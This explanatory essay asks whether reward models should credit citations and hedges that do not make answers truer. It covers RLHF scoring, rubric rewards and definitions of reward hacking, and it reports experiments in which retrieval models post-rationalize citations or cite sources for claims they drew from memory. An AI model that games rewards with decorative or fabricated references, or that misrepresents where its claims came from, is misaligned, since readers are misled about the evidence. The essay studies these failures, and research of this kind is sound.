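# Should reward models credit citations and hedging when they do not make an answer truer?

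## How reward models come to reward citations and hedging

A reward model is a machine-learning system that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this literature, the policy is the language model being trained, and a judge is whatever compares or grades its answers, which can be a person, a reward model, or a second language model following written instructions.

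Developers want a reward model's score to reflect, among other things, whether an answer is true. Citations and hedges (wording or numbers that lower a claim's stated confidence) are easier to see in a text than truth is. Both often accompany careful, correct answers, so a judge that cannot tell directly whether an answer is true may credit them instead. A feature credited because it usually accompanies something harder to observe is called a proxy feature. But a citation can accompany a false claim as easily as a true one.

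### One question, six answers

Suppose a user asks what year Alexander Fleming first reported penicillin in print. The correct answer is 1929. Here are six possible replies.

| Answer | Year given | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1929 (true) | A supporting citation: Fleming's 1929 paper on penicillium cultures in the British Journal of Experimental Pathology |
| B | 1929 (true) | Nothing |
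| C | 1922 (false) | An irrelevant citation: Fleming's 1922 paper in the Proceedings of the Royal Society, which exists but concerns lysozyme, an enzyme found in tears |
| D | 1922 (false) | A fabricated citation: "Penicillin: A Preliminary Note", The Lancet, 1922 |
| E | 1929 (true) | A hedge: "I think so, but I am not certain" |
| F | 1922 (false) | The same hedge, word for word |

Fleming noticed the mould's effect only in 1928, so the article in D cannot exist. But to a reader who has only the text and doesn't know the subject, A, C and D look much the same, because each has a year, an author and a journal. E and F differ only in the year.

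### Fitting a score to choices

The usual recipe dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on example answers, fitted a reward model to human comparisons of outputs, and then trained the language model against that reward model. Labelers preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

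The comparisons are simple things. A labeler reads a question with two answers and picks one, and the resulting record, known as pairwise preference data, holds the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way of turning such records into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

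P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score the reward model gives to answer A. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a labeler picks A. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B.

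With this method, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so there is no fixed score above which an answer counts as true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If a labeler has to choose between C and a bare "1922", both of which are false, whatever decides the choice (very likely the footnote) still goes into the data as a mark of quality.

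### Credit that nobody decided to give

One way a proxy feature gets into the reward is that the model is fitted to people's choices alone, without their reasons. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, observe that the reason for a given preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it. Any property of the text that helps to predict the choices will therefore move the score.

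In an invented example, labelers compare many pairs of answers that differ only in that one has a citation, and they pick the cited one three times out of four. The score difference that best fits these choices is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and this becomes the credit for a citation. If the labelers did not open the sources, their choices contain little that would separate Fleming's real penicillin paper from the imaginary one in The Lancet, so the reward model credits the presence of a reference. If the model has also learned some of the history and scores the year 1929 at 0.8 above 1922, the false answer D still beats the true answer B by 0.3, and the model predicts that labelers will prefer D 57 per cent of the time.

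Real preferences are more complicated than this. Hou and colleagues found that citations affect the choices of human and model judges, but the judges do not always prefer more citations. The same mechanism can raise or lower the score of a hedged answer. If labelers find hedging irritating, the fitted score will penalize it, and E will score lower than B although both give the right year.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes the success of surface features in this process to compression. People value many things in an answer, but the reward model has to reduce them to one number. According to the survey, it retains features that are easy to learn and reliably accompany approval, such as authoritative tone and formatting. Lambert's list of known biases in preference data includes verbosity, formatting habits and flattery of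 the user, and a preference for citations would fit easily on it. He adds that some of these biases, including flattery, reflect human tendencies that the instructions to labelers often fail to cover.

### From score to policy

Reinforcement learning then puts the score to use. The policy writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's internal parameters so that better-scoring answers become more probable and worse-scoring ones less so. Over many batches of questions the policy drifts towards whatever scores well. To keep it from drifting into odd text that happens to score highly, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise is

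average score − β × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of a frozen copy made before this stage of training. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that copy.

The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). With the citation credit of 1.1 from above and a β of 0.5, the odds of an answer with a citation, against the same answer without one, rise by a factor of nine. A policy that attached a reference to one answer in ten before training would attach one to half its answers afterwards. The increase is the same whether or not the claim is true. Actual training runs may not reach this optimum, but they push the policy in its direction.

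### Credit that somebody wrote down

Human comparisons are slow to collect, so many developers now prompt a language model to judge answers instead. Lambert reproduces an early prompt that lists qualities on which to compare two answers, such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. It includes a warning against letting the order or length of the answers affect the verdict, but no such warning about citations. The prompt that Hou and colleagues wrote for their own model judges lists "appropriate use of citations" as a criterion alongside relevance, accuracy and clarity, although the models could not open the sources. Such a judge would have to infer from the wording of answer C alone whether its citation is appropriate.

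A rubric makes the criteria even more explicit. It is a list of weighted items, usually written for one question and often by a language model, and a judge marks each item as met or not met. The usual formula for the reward, given in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), adds the weights of the desirable items that the answer meets and the undesirable items that it avoids, then divides by the total weight of all items. This score, between 0 and 1, replaces the reward model's score in training.

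For the Fleming question, a rubric might have three items: "gives the year 1929", with weight 5; "cites a source", with weight 3; and "acknowledges uncertainty", with weight 2. The last two are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including a citation or a hedge, whether or not what it includes is correct. Answer A then earns 0.8 and answer B 0.5. C and D earn 0.3 each, while a bare "1922" would earn nothing. A false answer with both the imaginary Lancet article and the hedge also earns 0.5, the same as the plain true answer.

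Even a careful rubric writer may reward citations just for being there, because users want sources they can follow up and "cites a source" is quick to write and to mark. "Cites a source that supports the claim" takes much more work. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 medical and scientific questions. They found that 90.2 per cent of the weight fell on presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. Only 8.6 per cent went to items that require the judge to check correctness independently or that forbid something. On HealthBench, a set of medical rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. Most of the presence items concern facts that the answer ought to mention, and the rest include disclaimers and formatting. Citations are not among the examples, but an item that only requires a footnote has the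 same structure. The same group found that a policy trained on such rubrics can improve its score while becoming less factually correct.

Some of the imbalance may come from the prompts people use to write rubrics. One such prompt for science questions, again in Lambert's book, allows a weight of up to 5 for each item an answer should satisfy, but only −1 or −2 for each common mistake.

When a program can recognise the correct answer to a question, developers can drop the judge. A short function compares the policy's final answer with the correct one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If asked to add up the primes below 20, for example, the policy gets 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. Applied to the Fleming question, the function would give 1 to A, B and E and 0 to the other three, regardless of footnotes or hedges. It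 would also give 1 to "1929" with an invented reference, because it checks only the year. The method also needs a known answer, and many of the open-ended questions in medicine or science where a reader would most like to see a source don't have one.

### The price of looking

Judges rely on such features mostly because they are easier to notice than to verify. A judge can see at a glance that answer D has a citation. To find out that the article does not exist, the judge has to search for it, fail to find it, and make sure that the search engine didn't just miss it. Answer C is harder to check, because its source is real and the judge has to read enough of it to see that it concerns lysozyme. A long answer may contain dozens of references to check.

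Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per question. At 20 dollars an hour, a dollar pays an annotator for three minutes to read two answers and choose one. A comparison by a language model costs less than a cent, but a judge that reads only the text it is given, like those of Hou and colleagues, does not check sources. The human annotators behind their data had access to the cited papers, but that does not show how many they read.

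If answers with citations are true more often than answers without them, a judge who cannot check the answers will be right more often by favouring those with citations. Problems begin when a model is trained to win the judge's approval.

### Reward hacking and the question itself

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They use the term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but gives the robot points only for the attic. The proxy therefore scores cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0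 points), even though the owner values the two clean rooms twice as much (2 to 1).

Citations fit the same pattern. The reward model in the invented example above scored D higher than B, so as a proxy it ranks a policy that always answers like D above one that always answers like B. Ranking the policies by truth reverses that order, which makes the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair. Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when policies can randomise their actions in any proportion, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. They concede that the definition is conservative, and they leave open whether limited training on a hackable proxy can be safe.

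A later definition comes closer to what happens in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and defines reward hacking as occurring when the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this as a single inequality and calls it less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Credit for citations could meet both conditions. Citations may well correlate with truth in the answers of a base policy that was never rewarded for citing, and maximising the credit would be reward hacking if the resulting policy gave fewer true answers than the base policy.

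None of this settles how a reward model should score the six answers, which requires a narrower question. Suppose a citation or hedge is added to an answer, nothing else changes, and the addition does not make the answer truer, just as citing the lysozyme paper does not make the claim that Fleming reported penicillin in 1922 any truer. Should the longer version score higher than the shorter one, the same, or lower? A reward model that does not raise the score in this case may still score A above B, provided that a supporting citation does make an answer truer.

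## What it means for a citation or a hedge to track truth

A feature of an answer tracks truth if, across many answers, it appears more often or in a different form when the claim is true than when it is false. A citation or hedge can be related to truth in four ways, each of which can hold without the others.

### Four relations

In the weakest sense, a citation or hedge tracks truth if it correlates with truth, meaning that a larger share of true answers than of false ones has it. Suppose a policy is usually right about well-documented subjects and tends to end its answers on them with a phrase such as "as reported in The Lancet". Suppose also that 60 of its 100 answers are true, and that the phrase appears in 45 of those and in 10 of the 40 false ones. Then 82 per cent of the answers with the phrase are true, compared with 33 per cent of those without it. But the policy adds the phrase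 after it has produced the answer, so the phrase can't have corrected anything, and it is too vague to lead a reader to an article.

Producing a feature can also improve the answer. One can test for this by asking the same policy the same questions with and without requiring the feature, and comparing how many answers are true. Suppose a hospital assistant must attach an internal record number to every reply. Opening the record to find the number leads it to correct some mistakes, which raises the share of true answers from 70 to 85 per cent. But patients cannot open the records, and because every reply has a number, its presence does not help them tell the remaining false replies from the true ones.

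A feature makes a claim checkable if it gives the reader a practical way to find out whether the claim is true. A program could end every answer about Fleming with a link to the right encyclopedia article, added after the policy has finished writing. An answer of "1922" would get the same link as an answer of "1929", so the link would not correlate with truth or make the year more accurate, but a reader who followed it would learn which year is right.

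Finally, a citation or hedge can be part of what the answer asserts. "Fleming probably reported penicillin in 1922" is a weaker claim than the same sentence without "probably". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) notes that some linguists treat such expressions as true whenever the probability of the event exceeds a threshold. On that view, "possibly 1922" could be true given the speaker's evidence, even though the year is wrong. A policy that put "probably" in front of everything would weaken all its claims, but the word would still not correlate with truth, improve the answers or help anyone check them. Citations usually leave the claim unchanged, except in a sentence that begins "According to Fleming's 1922 paper", which is a claim about the paper.

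To judge whether adding a citation or hedge makes an answer truer, we need to know whether it improves the answer and, for a hedge, how it changes what the answer asserts. A correlation between these features and accuracy isn't enough to show this.

### The links in a citation

A citation fails if its source doesn't exist, doesn't back the claim, or isn't reliable. It also matters whether the model used the source to write the answer or added it afterwards.

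Whether a cited source exists is the easiest of these to test. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) say that invented references are relatively easy to spot and are most common in models without a search component, such as early versions of ChatGPT. Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine fetches passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model cites them by number in its answer. The RAG model that Wallat and colleagues tested never cited a document outside the five it had received. But where invented references do occur, the same one can appear in many papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) reports that an investigation named GhostCite found the same fabricated citation in 16 independent papers, so anyone searching for that source would find it cited in several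 places.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a simple test of whether a source backs a claim. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". In their example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his album "Wonderwall Music" (November 1968). The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, even though the source doesn't state his age. The claim about penicillin fails when the source is Fleming's lysozyme paper. Programs often approximate the test with a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another.

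A statement can pass this test and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures and avoid judging whether the statement is true. A source's own text often doesn't show whether it is reliable. According to *sciwrite-lint*, a model has no access to a paper's retraction status while writing, so it cites a paper retracted for fabrication as readily as any other.

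The last link concerns how the answer was produced. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce that output. They were thinking mainly of training documents as contributive sources, but the distinction applies equally to passages that a search engine supplies.

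### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues base their definition of a faithful citation on this difference. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. It is faithful if the system also retrieved that document and the document had a causal effect on the claim.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model retrieves a document that names Berlin as the capital. If the model takes its answer from this document and cites it, the citation is faithful. The model may instead produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The citation is still correct, and the text is identical in both cases, so a judge who reads only the answer and its source can't tell them apart. Post-rationalization can also lead to an incorrect citation, for example of a document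 on Berlin's nightlife that merely contains the city's name.

To look for this behaviour, the researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. After the model answered, they took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens (words or pieces of words), added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. For example, when asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, the model named Carl Weathers. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model then cited that passage alongside two others. Adding the name did not make the passage evidence about the film, so the researchers counted such citations as signs of post-rationalization.

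| Passage that received the phrase | Questions | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage for it | Share of reappearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Rated relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The 57 per cent is the rate at which a planted phrase misled the model under the most tempting condition, so it doesn't mean that 57 per cent of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The researchers also checked whether the altered passages had become real evidence. Given only the altered passage, the model reproduced the phrase in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, against 30 to 43 per cent with passages it had originally cited. They had expected the first figure to be near zero and the second to be higher. They concluded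 that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim, which seems fair, though the gap between the two figures is narrower than one would like.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They copied four words from the model's own sentence into a retrieved passage that it had not cited. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0 and 14.8 per cent of the cited sentences tested on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1 per cent on a third, and 2.9 per cent on a set of web texts. Without the four words the rate is zero, because the model, run without randomness, gives the same answer to the same input. Part of the difference from Command R+ comes from how the results were counted. Khan and Bhuyan kept in their total the answers in which the phrase did not reappear, and Wallat's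 57 per cent would fall to 39 if divided by all 702 questions.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. After they plant matching words in the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites that summary. They concede that a model told to answer only from the passages might be following that instruction when it cites the cartoon, since the planted words do appear there. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from, since the model could have taken the name from the article on Ledger and still cited the cartoon. It does establish that a few matching words can redirect a citation. This fits van Dort and Heuss's *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which examined a model's internal computations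 and found that a separate process, based on rules of thumb, can produce the citation in parallel with the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where an answer came from. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model now gave the false value, the claim had come from the passages, and if it repeated the original, the claim had come from memory. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, for example, one model still answered 1037 and cited two passages for it. Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of these claims had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

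Those rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6 per cent when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3 per cent when it was more than a century off. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model that rejects an absurd date is behaving well.

They also found that natural language inference models could not identify which claims came from a model's memory. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the main one scored between 0.45 and 0.55. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a source that agrees with its answer, so checking for agreement cannot expose the claim. That is convincing for ordinary retrieval, but less so for their own experiment. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the passages cited for claims from memory contained the date in the claim, so a checker that compared the dates could have caught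 all of them. In this experiment, the checkers also failed at the simpler task of detecting that a source contradicts a claim.

Accurate answers don't guarantee that a model used its sources either. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to use a search engine and had another language model judge whether their reasoning took account of the search results. On one question set, Search-R1 and DeSA-7B gave almost the same share of correct answers (48.0 and 46.8 per cent) but scored 0.685 and 0.255 for using the retrieved information.

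How much faithfulness matters depends on whether a citation is supposed to improve the answer or make it checkable. A source that the model did not use cannot have improved the answer, but it can still let a reader check the claim. Fleming's 1929 paper confirms the year whether or not the model consulted it. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage which did not produce a claim cannot confirm it, but this seems too strong when a reader can open the source. Selective citation is a better reason for concern. If four of five passages contradict a model's wrong claim and it cites the fifth because it agrees, the cited passage supports the claim, but the reader gets a false picture of the evidence. Wallat and colleagues would like a model that answers from memory to leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. But a lawyer who wants to know whether a generated document follows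 local law may prefer a supporting source, wherever the sentence came from.

### Hedges that vary and hedges that don't

A hedge, by contrast, tracks truth if it is rarer or milder on true claims than on false ones. A single answer can't show whether it does. In the Fleming example, E and F have the same hedge, one on the right year and the other on a wrong one. A policy that hedges everything would produce both answers, and so would one that hedges only on questions it often gets wrong. We can tell these policies apart by checking whether they also hedge on questions they usually get right.

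If a policy states its confidence as a number, two properties need separate measures. The policy is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a share p is right. Of 100 answers with a stated confidence of 0.45, about 45 should be correct. The usual measure of how far a policy falls short, which Ulmer and colleagues use as well, is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

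ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70 per cent confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its hedge doesn't help a reader decide which answers to distrust. A second policy, also right 70 times, states 90 per cent confidence on every right answer and 80 per cent on every wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, which is poor, but a reader who noticed the pattern could find every mistake.

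The second policy is better at discrimination, which means telling right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The policy that always states 70 per cent scores 0.5, and the second policy scores 1. The same hedge on every answer can therefore be calibrated if its strength matches the policy's overall accuracy, but it can't discriminate.

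Verbal hedges are harder to score because they have no fixed value. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent. For words they measure instead whether hedges fall on wrong answers and strengtheners, such as "I am sure", on right ones. The statistic is Yule's Y, which in its standard form is

Y = (√(ab) − √(cd)) / (√(ab) + √(cd))

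where a is the number of hedged wrong answers, b strengthened right answers, c strengthened wrong answers and d hedged right answers. Y is 1 if hedges appear only on wrong answers and strengtheners only on right ones, 0 if the choice of wording is unrelated to correctness, and −1 if the pattern is exactly backwards. If a policy hedges every answer, b and c are zero and Y is undefined, because there is no variation to measure.

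People hedge for reasons that have little to do with the chance of error, such as politeness, deference to someone of higher status, or protecting themselves if they turn out to be wrong. Language models learn from human text, and their hedges also vary with the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, but varied the roles, so that a model might be answering a boss or an interrogator. Calibration shifted drastically from role to role, as did Yule's Y, which measures how well hedges and strengtheners match wrong and right answers. Across their tests, calibration error reached 44 per cent, and the placement of hedges and strengtheners ranged from perfect to the reverse of what it should be.

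Hedges can also be too rare to help much. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time and hedged in 7.5 per cent of its responses. Even if every hedge was in a wrong answer, almost nine in ten wrong answers had no hedge.

### Four hard cases

Whether the features in the following cases deserve credit is a separate question, but the definitions at least show what each of them does.

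Suppose an answer correctly gives the year 1929 but cites a Lancet article that does not exist. The article cannot support the date, and the model cannot have used it as a source. A reader who fails to find the article may even give up a true belief. The answer as a whole is less true than "1929" alone because it includes a false statement about the literature. An outsider might still learn something about a policy from its fabricated references, since they correlate with falsehood if the policy produces them mainly on subjects where it is often wrong.

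In an experiment by Abbas and colleagues, a model faithfully reported a false claim from a mistaken source. When they changed the launch year of the first iPhone to 1967 in the retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two of those passages. The citation is faithful by Wallat's definition because the passages support the claim and the model used them, but the source is unreliable. "According to these passages, the iPhone came out in 1967" would have been a true statement. The larger Qwen2.5-14B came close to this in about a quarter of its test records, where its answers included the altered value, the value it had learned in training, and an objection that the source looked wrong.

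A true claim with a hedge, like answer E, can look worse than the same claim without one. But suppose a policy says "I think so, but I am not certain" on questions where it is right 60 per cent of the time. Six in ten of these hedges will fall on true claims even though the policy is using the phrase correctly, and Yule's Y counts all six against it. If the policy answers 100 questions with a strengthener and gets 95 right, then answers another 100 with this hedge and gets 60 right, Y is only about 0.56, even if listeners take the two phrases to mean exactly 95 and 60 per cent. To reach 1, the policy would have to identify which of its uncertain answers were wrong, and it could then have changed them. The hedge in E doesn't make the year truer, but it does change the assertion, and a policy with a 40 per cent chance of error would overstate its evidence if it answered with a flat "1929".

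Finally, a model might state that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite five real, reliable sources that support the claim, even though it would have given the same answer without them. The first citation makes the claim checkable, but the other four add almost nothing. Such clusters could still correlate strongly with truth, because famous facts have many sources and models rarely get them wrong. Wallat and colleagues give a real example of needless citations. Asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma, a model attached five citations to the word "novel" and the book's title, and none to its answer, "three months". They warn that such citations distort any score that averages over every citation in an answer. If the five were correct and a sixth, on the three months, pointed to the wrong document, the answer would still score 83 per cent.

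## The argument for giving no credit when the feature does no work

Fleming's lysozyme paper does nothing to show that he reported penicillin in 1922, so answer C arguably shouldn't earn anything for citing it. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. On a factual question, the reward should measure how far an answer serves truth.
2. A citation or hedge is valuable only as a means to that end.
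3. In this answer, the citation or hedge does not serve truth at all.
4. Therefore it should earn nothing here.

The conclusion applies only to credit for the citation or hedge. If "1929" is the right year, the answer earns the same credit for being correct with or without a useless footnote.

The strength of the argument depends on what "serves truth" means, and a dispute in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, helps to clarify this. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates remarks that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does. Reliabilists, who define knowledge roughly as true belief from a reliable source, seem unable to explain why people value knowledge more. If reliability is good only because it leads to truth, it seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, spells out the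 principle behind this objection, which is that a property valuable only as a means to some good adds no value when that good is already present.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept its counterpart, that a mere means to a good adds no value when the good is absent. Since every belief is either true or false, the two principles together imply that having good grounds for a belief never makes it better. Carter and Jarvis take this as a reason to distrust the original principle, though other philosophers dispute their reasoning.

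Citations have the same problem. If only the truth of the sentence counted, no citation would ever earn credit, since even Fleming's 1929 paper only lets readers check the year in A. So the argument works only if serving truth means leaving readers with more accurate beliefs, or with a better chance of forming them. By that standard, the citation in A serves truth even though it doesn't affect whether the year is correct, but the citations in C and D don't.

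### Rewarding a habit

Rewards are used in training to change what the policy does next time, but Premise 1 treats them as judgments of single answers. A driving instructor may praise a learner for checking the mirror on an empty road because the habit will matter on a busy one. Similarly, citing sources might deserve credit even in answers where it achieves nothing.

Philosophers disagree about whether a good method adds value to its individual results. Zagzebski argues in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* that a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable source. She compares it to a good cup of espresso, which is no better for having come from a reliable machine, even though such a machine is good to own.

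In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) defend reliabilism by arguing that knowledge makes further true beliefs more likely than merely being right does. In their example, a driver heading to Larissa relies on a navigation system, which correctly directs them right at the first fork. If the system is reliable, it will probably be right at the next fork too, but there is no such assurance if it was merely lucky. The argument depends on four conditions: similar problems recur, the method is still available, the person tends to use it again, and it works in similar cases.

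Pritchard objects that this assigns the value to the wrong thing. A reliable coffee machine is worth having because it will make good coffee tomorrow, but that value belongs to the machine and doesn't improve today's cup.

His objection is convincing about coffee, but it doesn't defeat the case for rewarding habits, because developers score answers in order to improve the model that produces them. They care about the reward for one answer on Fleming because of its effect on later answers. Three of Goldman and Olsson's conditions also fit a policy in training fairly well. Users repeatedly ask similar questions, the policy keeps its methods, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

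The difficulty is whether the method works in similar cases. The method behind A might be to open a source, read it, and cite it if it supports the year. The method behind D is to attach something that looks like a reference. If both earn the same credit, training strengthens the look of a reference, since that is what they share. Similarly, if a driving instructor praises learners for turning their heads towards the mirror whether or not they look in it, many will learn only to turn their heads.

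One policy might look for a source on each of 100 questions and cite one only on the 60 where it finds support. Another might attach a plausible reference to all 100 answers, and 20 of those references happen to support the claim. With a uniform credit of 1 per citation, the careful policy gets 60 and the careless one gets 100. If only supporting citations earn credit, the careful policy still gets 60, but the careless one gets 20. So anyone who wants to reward good habits has a reason to reject uniform credit.

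The case for uniform credit is stronger when a policy never cites, because there are no supporting citations to reward. But developers can teach such a policy to cite by fine-tuning it on example answers with good citations, which avoids rewarding bad references.

Goldman and Olsson have another reply to the espresso argument that comes closer to justifying credit for every citation. They suggest that value can pass from a type of thing to each instance of it. People value money because it usually buys things they want, and they value a particular banknote even if nobody ever spends it. Goldman and Olsson admit that this is not enough, because relief from a headache is no better for having come from an aspirin. But some things that people first value as means come to count as good in themselves. Good motives usually lead to good actions, yet people admire a good motive even when it leads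 to nothing, and they think better of a good action that came from one. Goldman and Olsson propose that reliable ways of forming beliefs have also come to count as good in themselves.

Pritchard calls this a kind of fetishism. A miser treats money as good in itself, but that doesn't make it so. Goldman and Olsson present their proposal as a psychological hypothesis and concede that it lacks rigorous empirical support. It may well describe labelers, who could start out liking citations because cited answers are usually right and end up liking citations for their own sake. But this would explain how D comes to earn credit without justifying that credit.

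The comparison with motives suggests a more sympathetic view of C. Perhaps the policy searched for Fleming's papers, misread one, and cited it in error, much as a well-meaning person can do something useless. If the developer can see the search, it may deserve a reward, but that reward would be for the search and not for the mistaken footnote.

### Checkability and honesty

Another objection, to premise 2, is that truth isn't the only thing worth having in an answer. Pritchard, in *In Defence of Veritism*, notes that epistemologists once assumed truth was the fundamental epistemic good. Some now recognise several fundamental epistemic goods, and others replace truth with knowledge or understanding. Readers may also want to be able to check a claim, or to know how far to trust it, even if it is true.

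Whether such a good deserves its own credit depends on whether it is separate. Goldman and Olsson describe a bank certificate for a lump of gold in a safe-deposit box. The certificate has value, but having it as well as the gold does not make its owner twice as rich. By contrast, a thousand dollars plus a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of another thousand is worth more than a thousand dollars, because the second thousand is a different sum. Crediting A for the right year, and then again because answers with citations tend to be right, would be like counting the gold twice. Crediting it for giving readers a way to check the year is more like counting the lottery ticket, since an answer can be right without being checkable.

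If checkability matters, though, reward models should credit checkability itself, and D offers none because the article it cites does not exist. A reader of C can open the lysozyme paper and see that it doesn't support the claim. This may make the reader suspicious, but it doesn't reveal the right year, and a bare "1922" would not have wasted the reader's time on the wrong paper.

In *Veritism Unswamped*, Sylvan challenges premise 2 differently, arguing that something can owe all its value to truth without being a means to it. Appreciating a beautiful object is good only because beauty is good, even though appreciating it creates no more beauty. Similarly, forming beliefs with care for accuracy may be good because it is a fitting way to value accuracy. On this view, a careful citation could have some worth even if no reader followed it up.

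But this does little to justify crediting a citation added for show. In Sylvan's example, Alice does something beneficent because she values beneficence, and Beatrice does the same kind of thing as a publicity stunt, so Alice's act has greater worth. A policy that adds citations because they score well resembles Beatrice, if it resembles either of them.

For hedges, the separate good is honesty about confidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, a conceptual paper without experiments, points out that a policy whose internal probabilities are calibrated can still state every answer flatly, so that readers see only certainty. DeVilling proposes that the force of an assertion should be in proportion to the evidence for it, and expresses this as a ratio:

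Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from the evidence

An answer should aim for a value near 1. Values far above 1 indicate overstatement, and those far below it excessive caution.

By this standard, hedging does not always improve an answer. Adding "I think so, but I am not certain" moves the ratio closer to 1 when the evidence is thin, but further below 1 when the evidence is overwhelming. The imaginary article in D arguably makes matters worse, because it makes the claim seem more authoritative without adding evidence. DeVilling concedes that evidential support is hard to measure and that counting citations might reward verbosity.

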